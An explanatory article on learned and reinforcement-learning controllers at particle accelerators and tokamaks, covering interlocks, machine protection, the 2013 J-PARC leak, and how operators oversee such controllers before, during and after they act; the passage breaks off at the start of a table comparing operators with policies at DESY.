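# Learned controllers at particle accelerators and fusion experiments, and how operators oversee them

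## Accelerators, tokamaks and controllers that learn

A particle accelerator raises the energy of a beam of charged particles. A tokamak uses a ring of magnetic field to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles, and physicists build tokamaks to study nuclear fusion. Magnets, heating and power supplies need constant adjustment for these machines to run well, and engineers have usually written the rules for adjusting them by hand. In recent years, laboratories have begun to give part of this job to learned controllers, which are programs that learn from data or trial and error how to turn measurements into commands. Most are neural networks that repeat one narrow task. A newer kind, the language-model agent, is a large language model that plans a task and carries it out by calling control-room software. Human operators supervise both kinds, and automatic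 protection systems can stop the machine whichever kind is controlling it.

### What the machines do

Fermilab's *Concepts Rookie Book* (2025), the training text for new operators at the US particle physics laboratory, describes radio-frequency (RF) cavities and magnets as the main parts of an accelerator. An RF cavity is a hollow structure whose oscillating electric field pushes the particles forward. Dipole magnets bend the beam, quadrupole magnets focus it, and small corrector magnets compensate for local errors in the field. Devices that act on the beam, or on the plasma in a tokamak, are called actuators. Fermilab's control system connects a few hundred thousand devices of all kinds to the control room.

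Operators use the actuators to keep a few quantities near their targets. One is the orbit, the beam's path through the machine, measured by position monitors along the beam pipe. Another is the phase, the timing of the particles relative to the oscillating field. A particle that arrives early or late gets the wrong push. Operators worry most about beam loss, meaning particles that leave the beam and strike equipment, which they can heat, damage or make radioactive. Losing even a small fraction of the beam matters. At the Paul Scherrer Institut (PSI) in Switzerland, two cyclotrons, machines in which the beam spirals outward as it gains energy, together deliver a 1.42-megawatt beam. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 99.98% of the beam leaves the larger cyclotron safely.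 A loss of 0.02% would still come to about 280 watts.

The Soviet Union developed the tokamak in the 1960s, according to *The tokamak*, an explainer from the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The plasma sits in a ring-shaped vacuum vessel, where the magnetic fields from two sets of coils shape it and keep it off the walls. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Tokamaks* describes another large coil, the central solenoid. A strong electric current also flows through the plasma. Controllers must use the coils, gas valves and heating systems, such as beams of fast neutral atoms, to regulate this current and the plasma's position, shape and pressure.

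The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) in Lausanne has 19 control coils around a vessel 1.5 metres high. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) took as a reasonable aim keeping the plasma current within 5,000 amperes of a 150,000-ampere target and the plasma's outline within 2 centimetres of the desired shape. Physicists like to stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma keeps its heat better, but a tall plasma is also unstable. Once it starts to slip up or down, it accelerates until something pushes it back. A bad control failure can cause a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that dumps heat and force on the machine.

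### Who runs them

At Fermilab, the operators in the main control room are the first to respond to any alarm. They also tune the beam and keep losses low. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) describes the other roles, drawing on two rounds of interviews. A crew chief supervises the shift and assigns tasks. Machine experts, who know particular equipment in depth, take over repairs that the operators can't do. Engineers and technicians maintain hardware and software, and accelerator physicists study the data to find better settings.

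A tokamak runs in pulses, called shots, that typically last seconds, and people do much of their work between them. At NSTX-U, a tokamak at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), an operating procedure (PPPL, 2015) divides authority among three people. The session leader, normally one of the scientists who proposed the experiment, specifies the plasma conditions. The physics operator sets the machine up to produce them. The chief operating engineer is responsible for the machine and its support systems during the shift. Gerhardt (2014) explained to the experimenters in *XP/XMP Process* that this engineer also decides when a shot may go ahead. Session leaders were generally to give instructions only to the physics operator, so that the engineer could look after people and equipment without interference.

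*COE and Machine Operations* (Camp, 2015) describes the engineer's morning. Cooling water started at 7:00, and the test cell was cleared of people and closed at 7:30. Two shots followed with current in the coils but no plasma, first at half strength and then at full strength. After one standard plasma shot, usually between 8:00 and 8:30, the engineer handed plasma operations to the physics operator and session leader. Many of the people who want results from such a machine are visitors. The DIII-D tokamak in San Diego had 692 users in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the DOE Office of Science's page *DIII-D National Fusion Facility (DIII-D)*. A learned controller is therefore introduced into a control room where, by design, the person who wants the experiment is not the person who permits it.

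### From nanoseconds to hours

Particle beams move too fast for a person to follow. In KARA, an electron storage ring in Karlsruhe, one lap takes 370 nanoseconds. The particles also oscillate back and forth along the direction of travel, and each oscillation takes 110 to 143 microseconds, or 300 to 400 laps (Santamaria Garcia, Eichler and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement learning for particle accelerators*).

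Plasmas change more slowly, but still too fast for a human to react. Degrave and colleagues worked with vertical instabilities whose growth rates ran from 150 hertz to more than 1.4 kilohertz, so a small displacement grew about 2.7-fold in 7 milliseconds at the low end and in 0.7 milliseconds at the high end. Their controller issued a command every 0.1 milliseconds, or about seven commands in the time the fastest instability took to grow that much. Control loops on the same machine can also run at different speeds. In the experiments of *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), TCV's controller handled vertical position 10,000 times a second but radial position only 1,000 times a second, because an accurate radial estimate needs a slower calculation of the whole plasma's magnetic equilibrium.

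When the team at PSI changed the number of turns that the beam makes in the Injector 2 cyclotron, operators needed between 9 and 47 minutes of tuning each time to restore good running. Drift happens more slowly. Settings that were right in the morning may be slightly wrong by evening, because temperatures change between day and night and because magnets show hysteresis, meaning that the field depends on past currents as well as the present one.

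### Conventional control and its price

Conventional controllers combine two ingredients. Feedforward settings are currents and voltages that engineers calculate before the run from a model of the machine. Feedback then corrects whatever the model got wrong, most often by means of a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

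Here $e$ is the error, the gap between target and measurement, and $u$ is the correction sent to the actuator. If a plasma sits a centimetre too low, the proportional term pushes it up in proportion to the error. The integral term adds force for as long as the error persists, and the derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing, which damps overshoot. Someone has to choose the values of the three gains, $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$.

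A tokamak needs many control loops of this kind, and they interfere because each coil affects several features of the plasma's shape. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy for a machine with 10 to 20 shaping coils. Engineers calculate a matrix $T$ that predicts how small changes in coil current $\delta I$ alter the shape, $\delta y = T\,\delta I$. They then invert it, approximately because an exact inverse seldom exists, to find which combination of coils will cancel a given error. After that they can tune a set of separate PID loops. Accelerator engineers do the same with a response matrix to convert orbit errors into corrector currents. The separation is never perfect. On NSTX-U the shape loops disturbed the loop that held the plasma's vertical position, and Wai and colleagues calculated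 that a better decoupling would remove the resulting wobble.

Conventional control works, and computers have long carried it out. DIII-D has had a fully digital control system since 1993, according to *Physics operations with the DIII-D plasma control system* by Hyatt, Ferron and colleagues. But designing conventional controllers takes expert time, and Degrave and colleagues, who proposed an alternative, stressed the engineering effort required whenever the target plasma changes. Wai and colleagues concentrate on the conventional method because engineers can interpret it, operators can tune it easily and existing tokamaks already use it. A neural network gives up at least the first two of those advantages.

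### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, the reward. A small invented case shows the parts. A stretch of beam pipe has two position monitors and two corrector magnets, and the beam should run down the centre. The monitors read +3 mm and −1 mm. Those readings are the observation. The controller responds with an action, a small change to the current in each magnet, and the monitors now read +1 mm and −1 mm. A formula turns this outcome into the reward. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, gives one that researchers at CERN used for steering:

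$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}}\right)^2}$$

$N$ is the number of monitors, $x_i$ is the reading of monitor $i$, and $x_i^{\text{ref}}$ is its target, which is zero here. The old readings would have scored −2.24, the new ones score −1, and a perfect beam would score 0.

Training maximises the total reward over a run of steps, with later steps counting somewhat less. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a cautious correction that scores −1 now and −0.2 on the next step totals −1.18. A bolder one scores −0.8 now but drives a magnet to its current limit, so the next step also scores −0.8 and the total is −1.52. Training therefore favours the cautious correction, despite its lower first score.

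The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and is usually a neural network. Early in training, its actions are little better than random. The algorithm records what followed each action and adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher total reward more likely, without being given the correct actions. The policy doesn't learn goals that the reward formula leaves out. The reward above omits beam loss, for example, so an engineer who wants to limit it has to add a term. After training, engineers often freeze the policy so that it doesn't change while it controls the machine. The alternative is online learning, in which the policy keeps changing with data from the real machine.

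Santamaria Garcia (2026) estimates in *RL in Particle Accelerators* that learning by trial and error takes roughly 100,000 to 100 million steps in simulation, while a real accelerator allows about a thousand steps per day of beam time. At that rate, even 100,000 steps would take 100 days of beam time. Most training therefore happens in a simulator. Where a physics simulation is too slow or too inaccurate, researchers may build a surrogate model, which is a fast learned approximation of the machine.

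A surrogate model and a policy are easy to confuse because both can be neural networks. The surrogate predicts what the instruments will read at given settings, while the policy uses the readings to choose what to change. At PSI, Haj Tahar and colleagues fitted a surrogate to more than 63 days of archived operation. It predicted the readings of eight phase probes from 21 inputs, including magnet currents, voltages and temperatures. The policy trained on this surrogate, which issued no commands itself.

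Many accelerators already automate their tuning with an optimiser instead of a trained policy. Bayesian optimisation is the leading example. It tries a setting on the machine, measures how good the beam is, and fits a statistical model that predicts beam quality from the settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then uses the model to pick the next setting to try. The search produces one good group of settings for the machine as it was at the time. *Reinforcement Learning in Particle Accelerators*, by Santamaria Garcia, Xu and colleagues, points out that if conditions change, performance may suffer until the optimiser has built a new model from fresh measurements. A trained policy skips the search and computes its next correction directly from the current readings, but it requires simulation, training and engineering beforehand. Bayesian optimisation will usually take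 less work for a job that comes up once, or on a machine whose layout changes often.

### Why facilities want them

The most obvious reason to use a learned controller is to save time, since beam time is scarce and experiments can't run while operators retune the machine. A policy that follows drift could also spare operators from making small corrections through the night. In fusion, the greater appeal is a wider range of experiments. If a physicist can specify a new plasma shape through a reward, and training produces the controller, a shape that once took weeks of specialist design might become worth trying on a hunch.

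The most demanding reason for using learned controllers comes from accelerator-driven reactors, which do not yet exist at full scale. The core of such a reactor cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, so a powerful proton beam supplies the missing neutrons. The reaction dies away when the beam stops, which makes the design attractive for safety, but every interruption also cools the core abruptly and strains its materials. *High Intensity for Accelerator Driven Systems (ADS)* (Dorda, 2026) gives the requirement as fewer than 10 interruptions longer than a few seconds in 90 days. Research accelerators operate to looser standards. The design report *IsoDAR@Yemilab* (2025) cites experience at PSI that many beam trips occur in normal operation, some of them without a real emergency. When an RF cavity failed in PSI's larger cyclotron, retuning the others restored the beam within several minutes,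 whereas a reactor would need it back in seconds.

Spare hardware is another way to close that gap, besides machine learning. MYRRHA, the Belgian project that Dorda describes, plans a complete second injector and enough spare amplifier power for neighbouring cavities to take over from one that fails. But the neighbours, the focusing magnets and the orbit correctors then all need new settings, faster than a person could work them out. Haj Tahar and colleagues, most of whom work for Transmutex, a company developing such a reactor, see this as a job for RL. Their trial at PSI dealt with the slower problems of tuning and drift, and left recovery within seconds for later.

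## Machine protection: what interlocks stop and what they miss

Laboratories can let a learned controller act on a working machine because a separate machine protection system will stop the beam or plasma if damage threatens, whatever the controller commands. Schmidt (2016), in *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines*, describes the system's parts as monitors on the beam and hardware, a means of stopping the beam safely, and an interlock system that connects them.

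Machine protection guards equipment, while personnel safety systems guard people, mostly by keeping them out of areas where a beam may run. The two aims can conflict. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 26.7-kilometre ring near Geneva, the personnel system moves beam stoppers into the beam's path if it detects an intruder during operation. A circulating beam would damage the collider if it hit those stoppers, according to *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies* (2016), so engineers also connected the personnel system to the beam dump.

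The protection system is separate from ordinary control and overrides it when a measurement crosses a set limit. Alarms, which an operator can ignore, don't count as protection in this sense. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) distinguishes alarms from interlocks by their effect: an alarm gives people information, while an interlock restricts what the machine can do next.

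### From a stray proton to the beam dump

Each LHC beam stores 360 megajoules at design energy, equivalent to 80 kilograms of explosives (Wenninger, 2016, *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*). The magnets that steer the beam stop superconducting if they absorb about 10 millijoules per cubic centimetre, so a beam loss far too small to damage anything can still halt the machine.

If a magnet's power supply fails and the beam begins to drift, protons at the beam's edge strike the collimators, the blocks closest to the beam. The debris reaches some of the roughly 4,000 loss monitors around the ring. The monitors can send a dump request within 80 microseconds, slightly less than the 89 microseconds of one lap, according to *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (2020). Magnet supplies, RF cavities, the experiments and the operators' inhibit buttons feed the same interlock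 system, which had 189 inputs when Wenninger described it.

The request travels along a permit loop, which carries a signal around the ring as long as the inputs allow beam. Each beam has two loops running in opposite directions, so a request always reaches the dump by the quicker route. The absence of the signal, according to *Machine Protection* (2016), also counts as a request, so a cut cable stops the beam too.

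The dump system waits for a 3-microsecond gap in the stream of particles and then fires 15 fast magnets that kick the beam out of the ring. Other magnets sweep the beam across a 10-metre carbon block, because a beam that stayed on one spot could drill several metres into the carbon. This takes up to three laps, or 270 microseconds. Including detection, the whole process takes about 350 microseconds at worst.

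Sakharov writes the condition that any such chain must meet as

$$\tau_{\text{det}}+\tau_{\text{logic}}+\tau_{\text{comm}}+\tau_{\text{act}}+\tau_{\text{phys}}<\tau_{\text{avail}}$$

An interlock can prevent damage only if the total time needed to detect the fault, evaluate it, transmit the request, operate the actuator and bring the machine to a safe state is shorter than the time between the start of the fault and the point of no return. Some faults leave too little time for any active response. If the dump magnets fire out of step with the gap in the beam, they immediately spread part of the beam across the machine, and only fixed absorbers can catch it. Wenninger estimates that the magnets fire spontaneously about once a year.

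Engineers sometimes have to disable an interlock, for example while commissioning the machine. The LHC allows this only when the beam is too weak to do damage. A dedicated system measures the beam's energy and intensity and sets a flag to show whether this condition is met. Operators may mask (disable) certain interlock inputs while the flag is true, but all masks stop applying when it turns false. The alternative was to loosen thresholds by hand for each test, which relies on somebody restoring them correctly afterwards.

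CERN based the limit on an experiment in which it fired 450 GeV protons into metal targets and found that copper suffered damage from about $2\times10^{12}$ of them. Simulations extended the result to higher energies, giving a safe intensity that scales as

$$I_{\text{safe}}\propto E^{-1.7}$$

The permitted intensity falls about a hundredfold, from $5\times10^{11}$ protons at injection (450 GeV) to roughly $5\times10^{9}$ at the full 7 TeV. A single normal bunch holds $10^{11}$ protons, and a full beam has up to 2,808 bunches. The rule proved too strict for commissioning because the beam position monitors gave misleading readings with weak bunches, so CERN introduced a relaxed version that permits two or three normal bunches at top energy. Limiting the intensity also makes sense when first testing a new learned controller. Such tests are imperfect, though, because particles in an intense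 beam repel one another more strongly and the beam behaves differently.

### A tokamak has no beam dump

The LHC can discard its beam in a fraction of a millisecond by steering it into a beam dump. A tokamak has no equivalent for its plasma, so the surrounding structure has to absorb much of the plasma's energy in a disruption.

Operators prefer a controlled ramp-down, in which the controller lowers the heating and plasma current step by step while still controlling the plasma's position and shape, which shift as the current falls. This requires the same coils, measurements and feedback as normal running, so it may not be possible if the controller has failed.

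When a disruption is unavoidable, a mitigation system injects gas or fragments of frozen pellets into the plasma. The added atoms make the plasma radiate its heat across the whole wall, so no single spot takes most of it. This reduces the damage, but the shot still ends abruptly and the vessel is still subjected to large forces.

ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, uses separate systems for control and protection. Its plasma control system steers the plasma and carries out ramp-downs. A central interlock system protects the hardware, and a third system protects people and the environment. This separation limits how far a fault in the control software can spread. But after an interlock switches off the heating, the plasma still carries a current, and reducing that current gently requires a working control system.

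### The independence argument

The usual case for tolerating an untrusted controller is that nobody needs to understand it in order to keep the machine intact, provided that the protection system is independent of it. The same reasoning already covers human operators, who also make mistakes. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Engineers know the ways in which bad commands could cause damage.
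2. Instruments outside the controller's reach measure each of them.
3. The protection system acts before the damage occurs.
4. The stop is itself safe.

Sakharov distinguishes independence from redundancy. Two redundant monitoring channels may still share a power supply, software or dump magnets, so that one fault can disable both. Similarly, a learned controller and an interlock could both go wrong if they read the same faulty sensor.

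The LHC's history is a reason not to assume that engineers know every hazard. On 19 September 2008, nine days after beams first circulated, a defective joint between two magnets started an electric arc with no beam involved. About 600 megajoules of magnetic energy escaped, and 53 magnets needed repair or replacement. Sakharov notes that the helium flow substantially exceeded the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis, even though the engineers had studied their machine for years. Learned controllers are a further reason for caution, because they can arrive by trial and error at combinations of settings that no operator would think of trying.

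Interlocks can also miss slow damage, because they trip only when a measurement crosses a threshold, and a machine can run normally below that threshold while its condition worsens. The larger PSI cyclotron loses up to about 280 watts of beam. If a policy raised that loss by half, to about 420 watts, and the interlocks were set to trip at a higher figure, they would not respond. Over months the equipment would become more radioactive, and repair crews would have to wait longer before approaching it or accept a higher dose. Catching this requires a limit on accumulated loss, a penalty for loss in the reward, or a person who looks at the trend.

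Accelerator engineers have worked hardest on the timing premise, and the LHC's layers of fast electronics and fixed absorbers give good grounds for accepting it there. The safety of the stop varies much more. Dumping the LHC beam does no harm, but a sudden stop on a tokamak can be the accident that operators want to avoid. In an accelerator-driven reactor, a stop is safe for the beamline, but the core can tolerate only a few long ones. A learned controller that tripped such a machine every morning could satisfy the first three premises and still be useless. Frequent trips can also hide genuine faults among the needless interventions, as Sakharov mentions in passing.

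Teams therefore often set tighter limits within the facility's own. The team at PSI put software interlocks around its learned controller. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes how lower levels of that machine's control system can reject a request for beam power. The independence argument is strongest for sudden, well-understood faults on machines that can stop harmlessly, so it covers much of what could instantly wreck an accelerator but less of what could go wrong on a tokamak.

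### When the trigger is learned

So far the protective equipment has followed fixed rules. Researchers have also tried to train programs to predict faults and stop the machine before they happen.

The Spallation Neutron Source (SNS) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee fires 60 pulses of protons a second at a mercury target. A current monitor compares the beam entering its superconducting section with the beam leaving it, and aborts the pulse if too much is missing. Equipment failures cause these errant pulses. According to *Uncertainty aware anomaly detection to predict errant beam pulses in the SNS* (2021), earlier pulses should carry signs of trouble because nearly all the equipment affects the beam. A pre-emptive stop would lose about one second of operation, according to *Review of Time Series Forecasting Methods and Their Applications to Particle Accelerators* (2022).

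Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Errant Beam Prognostics with Conditional Modeling for Particle Accelerators*, trained a neural network to compare each pulse with a known good one and score how much they differ. Operators kept changing the beam's settings, which changed what a normal pulse looked like, so the team also gave the network eight of those settings. On archived pulses, this version caught 33% of the faults in advance, compared with 24% without the settings. Both figures are for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the highest that operators and other experts at the facility would accept.

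At 60 pulses a second, a machine produces 5.18 million pulses a day, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean about 5,200 errors a day. The table multiplies this pulse count by the published error rates, including those from *Uncertainty Aware Deep Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2023), and by a stricter rate of 1 in 10,000.

| False alarms per normal pulse | Needless aborts per day | Faults caught in tests |
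|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25,920 | over 40% (*Uncertainty Aware Deep Learning for Particle Accelerators*) |
| 0.1% | 5,184 | 33% (Rajput and colleagues) |
| 0.05% | 2,592 | over 64%, or 45% on an unfamiliar fault type (*Review of Time Series Forecasting Methods and Their Applications to Particle Accelerators*) |
| 0.01% | 518 | – |

If each of the 5,184 aborts lasted one second, they would take up about 86 minutes, or 6% of the day. The SNS aims for availability above 95%, so the false alarms alone would exceed its allowance for downtime. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the loss would be about nine minutes, which looks tolerable.

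Most of the alarms would still be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine produced 50 errant pulses a day. A predictor with the accuracy that Rajput and colleagues reported would catch about 17 of them and raise more than 5,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 300 would be right. For useful aborts to equal needless ones, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 300,000 normal pulses. Real false alarms probably come in clusters, when something harmless changes in the beam, so some hours could bring many more than the average.

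A missed fault does much less harm at the SNS than on a tokamak, because the conventional current monitor at the SNS still aborts the errant pulse when it comes. The learned predictor only adds a chance to act earlier. If a tokamak's disruption predictor misses, mitigation may start too late, and if it raises a false alarm, it may end a good shot with a burst of gas. Even a low false-alarm rate per decision can stop many healthy shots. A predictor that makes a decision every millisecond makes 5,000 decisions in a five-second shot. With one false alarm per 10,000 decisions, and errors independent of one another, it would needlessly stop 39% of healthy shots. The true figure would be lower because successive readings resemble each other. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per decision or per shot.

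Prediction can also replace some stops. DIII-D's traditional safeguard against vertical instability shuts the plasma down just before it reaches the limit. COTS Journal's *New technique allows sustaining fusion plasmas near peak performance in real time* describes an alternative by DIII-D researchers Jayson Barr and Brian Sammuli. Their neural network estimates the instability's growth rate every millisecond, and the control system uses the estimate to hold the plasma just short of the limit. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, so the system can act more cautiously when the uncertainty is high. Fewer shutdowns would benefit a power plant, but the plasma spends longer near the limit, where a wrong estimate leaves less time to recover.

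### Restarting after a trip: J-PARC, 2013

Protection systems stop machines, and people usually decide when to restart them. On 23 May 2013, people at J-PARC, a proton accelerator complex in Tokai, Japan, got that decision wrong in an incident that did not involve a learned controller.

The 6.6-centimetre gold target at J-PARC's Hadron Experimental Facility normally received about $3\times10^{13}$ protons over two seconds. A feedback system adjusted a magnet to keep the flow even. On the morning of the leak, the magnet's power supply failed to follow its commands for about 0.3 seconds and then jumped to 159 amperes. *Radioactive Material Leak at the Hadron Experimental Facility of J-PARC* (Koseki and Naito, 2014) reports that $2\times10^{13}$ protons struck the target within 5 milliseconds. The power supply needed more than 6 milliseconds to shut down after detecting a fault, so it could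 not have cut the pulse short. At the time, an abnormal deviation in the current triggered only a warning. An interlock that triggered when the supply first stopped following commands might have had 0.3 seconds to act.

The machine protection system stopped the beam at 11:55. JAEA and KEK's *大強度陽子加速器施設Ｊ-ＰＡＲＣハドロン実験施設における放射性物質の漏えいについて* (2013), a report to Japan's nuclear regulator from J-PARC's two operators, describes what followed. The power-supply specialist saw a "tracking error" that had never occurred before and could not explain it, but the signal reset normally. Two other signals from the magnet supplies were familiar and usually harmless. The accelerator shift leader suspected that an extraction magnet had misfired, which happened every few months. After checking the beamline, the staff fired one test pulse, which reached the target as expected. Continuous beam resumed at 12:08.

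The target was already damaged. At about 12:15 the experimenters' yield of secondary particles had dropped to about 40% of normal. The facility's shift leader thought the beam was slightly misaligned and adjusted it until the yield recovered, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis. By 13:30 radiation in the experimental hall had reached about ten times the usual level. Operators stopped the beam at 14:26. Staff then ran ventilation fans to check the radiation monitors, and the readings fell. The shift leader and a senior colleague concluded that a misaligned beam had made the air radioactive, and the beam came back on at 15:32 so they could realign it. The beam stopped for the last time at 16:15. Workers began to leave the hall at 17:30, shortly after a specialist who had studied the beam data phoned to warn that the target might be damaged.

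In *Present Status of J-PARC*, Koseki and Hasegawa report that the 34 exposed workers received doses of 0.1 to 1.7 millisieverts, all below the legal limit, and attribute the malfunction to an ageing circuit board. The fans had also carried radioactive material outside the building. JAEA and KEK concluded that staff had resumed operation without sufficiently investigating the cause.

Each step had a plausible reason. The test pulse showed that the accelerator could deliver beam to the target, but not what condition the target was in. The staff were also misled by similar trips that had ended harmlessly after a reset. A learned controller that often tripped its machine would give operators more of this misleading experience.

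J-PARC cut the power supply's shutdown time to under 1 millisecond, lowered its maximum current from 340 to 120 amperes, and set the beam to stop automatically if the current deviated abnormally. It also changed who may restart the beam. Under the rules that J-PARC (2013) presented to the prefecture's safety committee, the shift crew may resume operation after a minor fault only if its cause and effects are known. After any ambiguous event, the facility goes on alert and the beam stays off until the facility manager has gathered the relevant people, confirmed that every abnormality and any knock-on effects have been resolved, and obtained the radiation protection officer's consent. The Hadron facility resumed beam for users on 24 April 2015, almost two years after a restart that had taken 13 minutes, according to *Recovery from the great earthquake in 2011 and a radioactive material leak*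 (Bessho, 2022).

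## What operators can oversee when the machine is faster than they are

Interlocks can stop a machine that is about to damage itself, but people still have to decide what the machine should do and how much of its adjustment to leave to a program. Facilities give learned controllers different amounts of authority, and most cases fall into four grades.

The lowest grade is advice, where the program calculates something useful and a person decides whether to act on it. In *Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable Simulations for Autonomous Tuning and Control*, Kaiser (2025) fitted a simulation to 51 measurements from an accelerator at the German laboratory DESY to estimate how far its focusing magnets were from their proper positions. Engineers could then choose whether to use the estimates to realign the magnets.

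With more authority, the program becomes an optimiser. An operator starts it, and it changes settings by itself for a few minutes, until the beam is good enough or the operator stops it. Under setpoint control, the next grade, the learned controller keeps running during normal operation, but it only sends targets to conventional controllers, which work the hardware and can reject a target outside their limits, as on DIII-D. Under direct command, the highest grade, the policy controls the actuators itself, restricted only by limits and interlocks. Degrave and colleagues ran a policy on the TCV tokamak that commanded its control coils directly.

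| Authority | Who chooses the goal | Who can veto, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The operator | The operator, before every action |
| Optimiser that an operator starts and stops | The operator, at the start of each run | The operator, between steps or by ending the run |
| Setpoints sent to conventional controllers | Operators or physicists, before the run | Conventional controllers, at each setpoint; the operator, by returning to fixed setpoints |
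| Direct command of actuators | Designers, through the reward; physicists, through the targets for a shot | Automatic limits, at each command; people, before the run, or during it if the fault is slow |

The grades overlap in practice. DESY's optimiser also sends setpoints, to magnet power supplies, but it runs only when an operator asks for it. The grade is also a poor guide to who is in charge. If a busy operator accepts every suggestion, an advisory program has about as much influence as one that commands the magnets itself.

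### Approval at millisecond speed

If an operator needs one second to judge a proposed command, the policy on TCV would issue 10,000 more in that time. The policy couldn't wait for the operator's decision, because the plasma's vertical instability would grow out of control long before the second was up.

Operators are little better off with slower controllers. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) describes PACMAN, a framework that links several learned models and controllers on DIII-D and repeats its whole cycle about every 20 milliseconds. In one experiment, a model predicted a tearing mode, an instability that breaks up the magnetic surfaces holding in the heat, about 200 milliseconds in advance, which left about ten cycles to change the plasma. In that time, a person could have done little more than press a button chosen in advance.

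People therefore have to oversee the controller mostly before and after it acts. They choose the goal and the limits beforehand, keep some means of stopping the run, and study the records afterward. PACMAN's users, for instance, set minimum and maximum values for its commands. Control rooms already oversee PID loops this way, without anyone approving individual corrections. But an engineer can work out how a PID controller will respond to a given error by reading its three gains. Nobody can do the same by reading the thousands of weights in a neural network, so people have to rely more on the limits and the records.

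A stop is useful only if someone can use it in time, so the timing condition for interlocks applies here too, with the operator's reaction time included. People take about a fifth of a second to react to a signal they expect, and often much longer to make sense of one they don't. At J-PARC the damaging pulse lasted 5 milliseconds, so no operator could have cut it short. An operator is also too slow to stop a vertical instability in a tokamak, but has time to stop a beam loss that grows over an hour or a controller that is steering steadily toward the wrong target.

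A stop button doesn't protect against faults that develop faster than an operator can react. It can still help with mistakes in choosing the controller's goal, many of which show up slowly. On a tokamak, though, even a timely stop helps only if another controller can take over the plasma.

### Judging each shot afterwards

Review has a different weakness, which is that it comes after the damage. A series of fusion experiments shows its uses and its limits. *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment* (Baltz, Trask and colleagues, 2017) describes the "Optometrist" algorithm, which Google and the fusion company Tri Alpha Energy (TAE) tried on a machine called C-2U. The machine, which was not a tokamak, held a compact plasma for up to about 10 milliseconds, and the crew could fire a shot about every eight minutes.

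C-2U had more than a thousand settings, which the team reduced to about 20 combined ones for most runs. A program changed these at random, starting from the settings of a reference shot. The crew fired a shot with the new settings, and a human expert compared the results with the reference. If the new shot was better or "about the same", it became the reference for the next change. The program was a random search, not a learned controller, but a learned controller could also propose settings and leave a person to judge the results.

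The team used the method for 150 shots on seven days in September 2015. At first the experts wanted a plasma that stayed stable for longer, and they ignored its temperature. Then an operator noticed that the plasma's total energy briefly rose in some shots, and the team began to pursue that rise instead. In the best shot, heating exceeded losses by more than 0.1 megawatts, while a typical shot lost between 0.6 and 1 megawatt. Repeats on the same day and three days later showed the same rise in energy.

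This is good evidence for leaving the choice of goal to people. A reward written on the first day would have scored only stability, so a program maximising it would have gained nothing by following up the rise in energy. It is weaker evidence that the experts' choices were better than an automatic score, because the team did not report a matching series of shots without the experts.

The experts could also reject settings that produced an excellent plasma but seemed likely to damage the machine. However, they could do so only after a shot, and Baltz and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe combination of settings might not be recognised until it had been tried. The algorithm usually made modest random changes, but it occasionally made a very large one on purpose, to avoid missing possibilities far from the current settings. Review could stop the team from repeating a dangerous shot or moving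 closer to one, but it couldn't prevent the first, and the team knew that bad settings could lead to weeks or months of repairs.

So review is adequate only where the first failure is survivable, and other measures have to ensure that it is. Similarly, Santamaria Garcia and colleagues recommend letting policies learn by trial and error on a real accelerator only if the machine is safe to begin with, such as a low-energy electron accelerator, or is protected by an excellent interlock system.

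### Beam tuning at DESY

The speed argument doesn't apply to everything a learned controller does. ARES, a small electron accelerator at DESY in Hamburg, has a section with three quadrupole magnets, two steering magnets and a screen that shows the beam. The operator chooses where the beam should hit the screen and how wide and tall the spot should be, and then a person or a program has to find the right magnet settings. *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues, 2023) reports that a trained policy took 0.0002 seconds to choose its next move, while Bayesian optimisation took 0.7 seconds. Each step still took 10 to 20 seconds, because the magnets had to settle and the screen had to produce a new picture.

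Kaiser, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning*, compared the two methods. They trained the policy for six million steps in simulation, and measured success by the average error in the beam's horizontal and vertical position and size:

$$D = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left|b_i - b_i'\right|$$

Here $b_i$ is a measured value and $b_i'$ is the operator's target. In 300 simulated trials, the policy beat Bayesian optimisation 96% of the time and reached a median error of 4 micrometres. On the real machine it won 13 of 22 trials. If the two methods were equally good, the policy would still win at least that many about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The errors are stronger evidence, because the policy's median was about 24 micrometres, close to the 20 that the screen can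 resolve and about half the error of Bayesian optimisation.

The team also compared two expert operators with three policies on the same target beam, as Kaiser's dissertation describes in detail. Each policy was trained from a different random starting point.

| | Two expert operators | Three policies |
|---|---|---|
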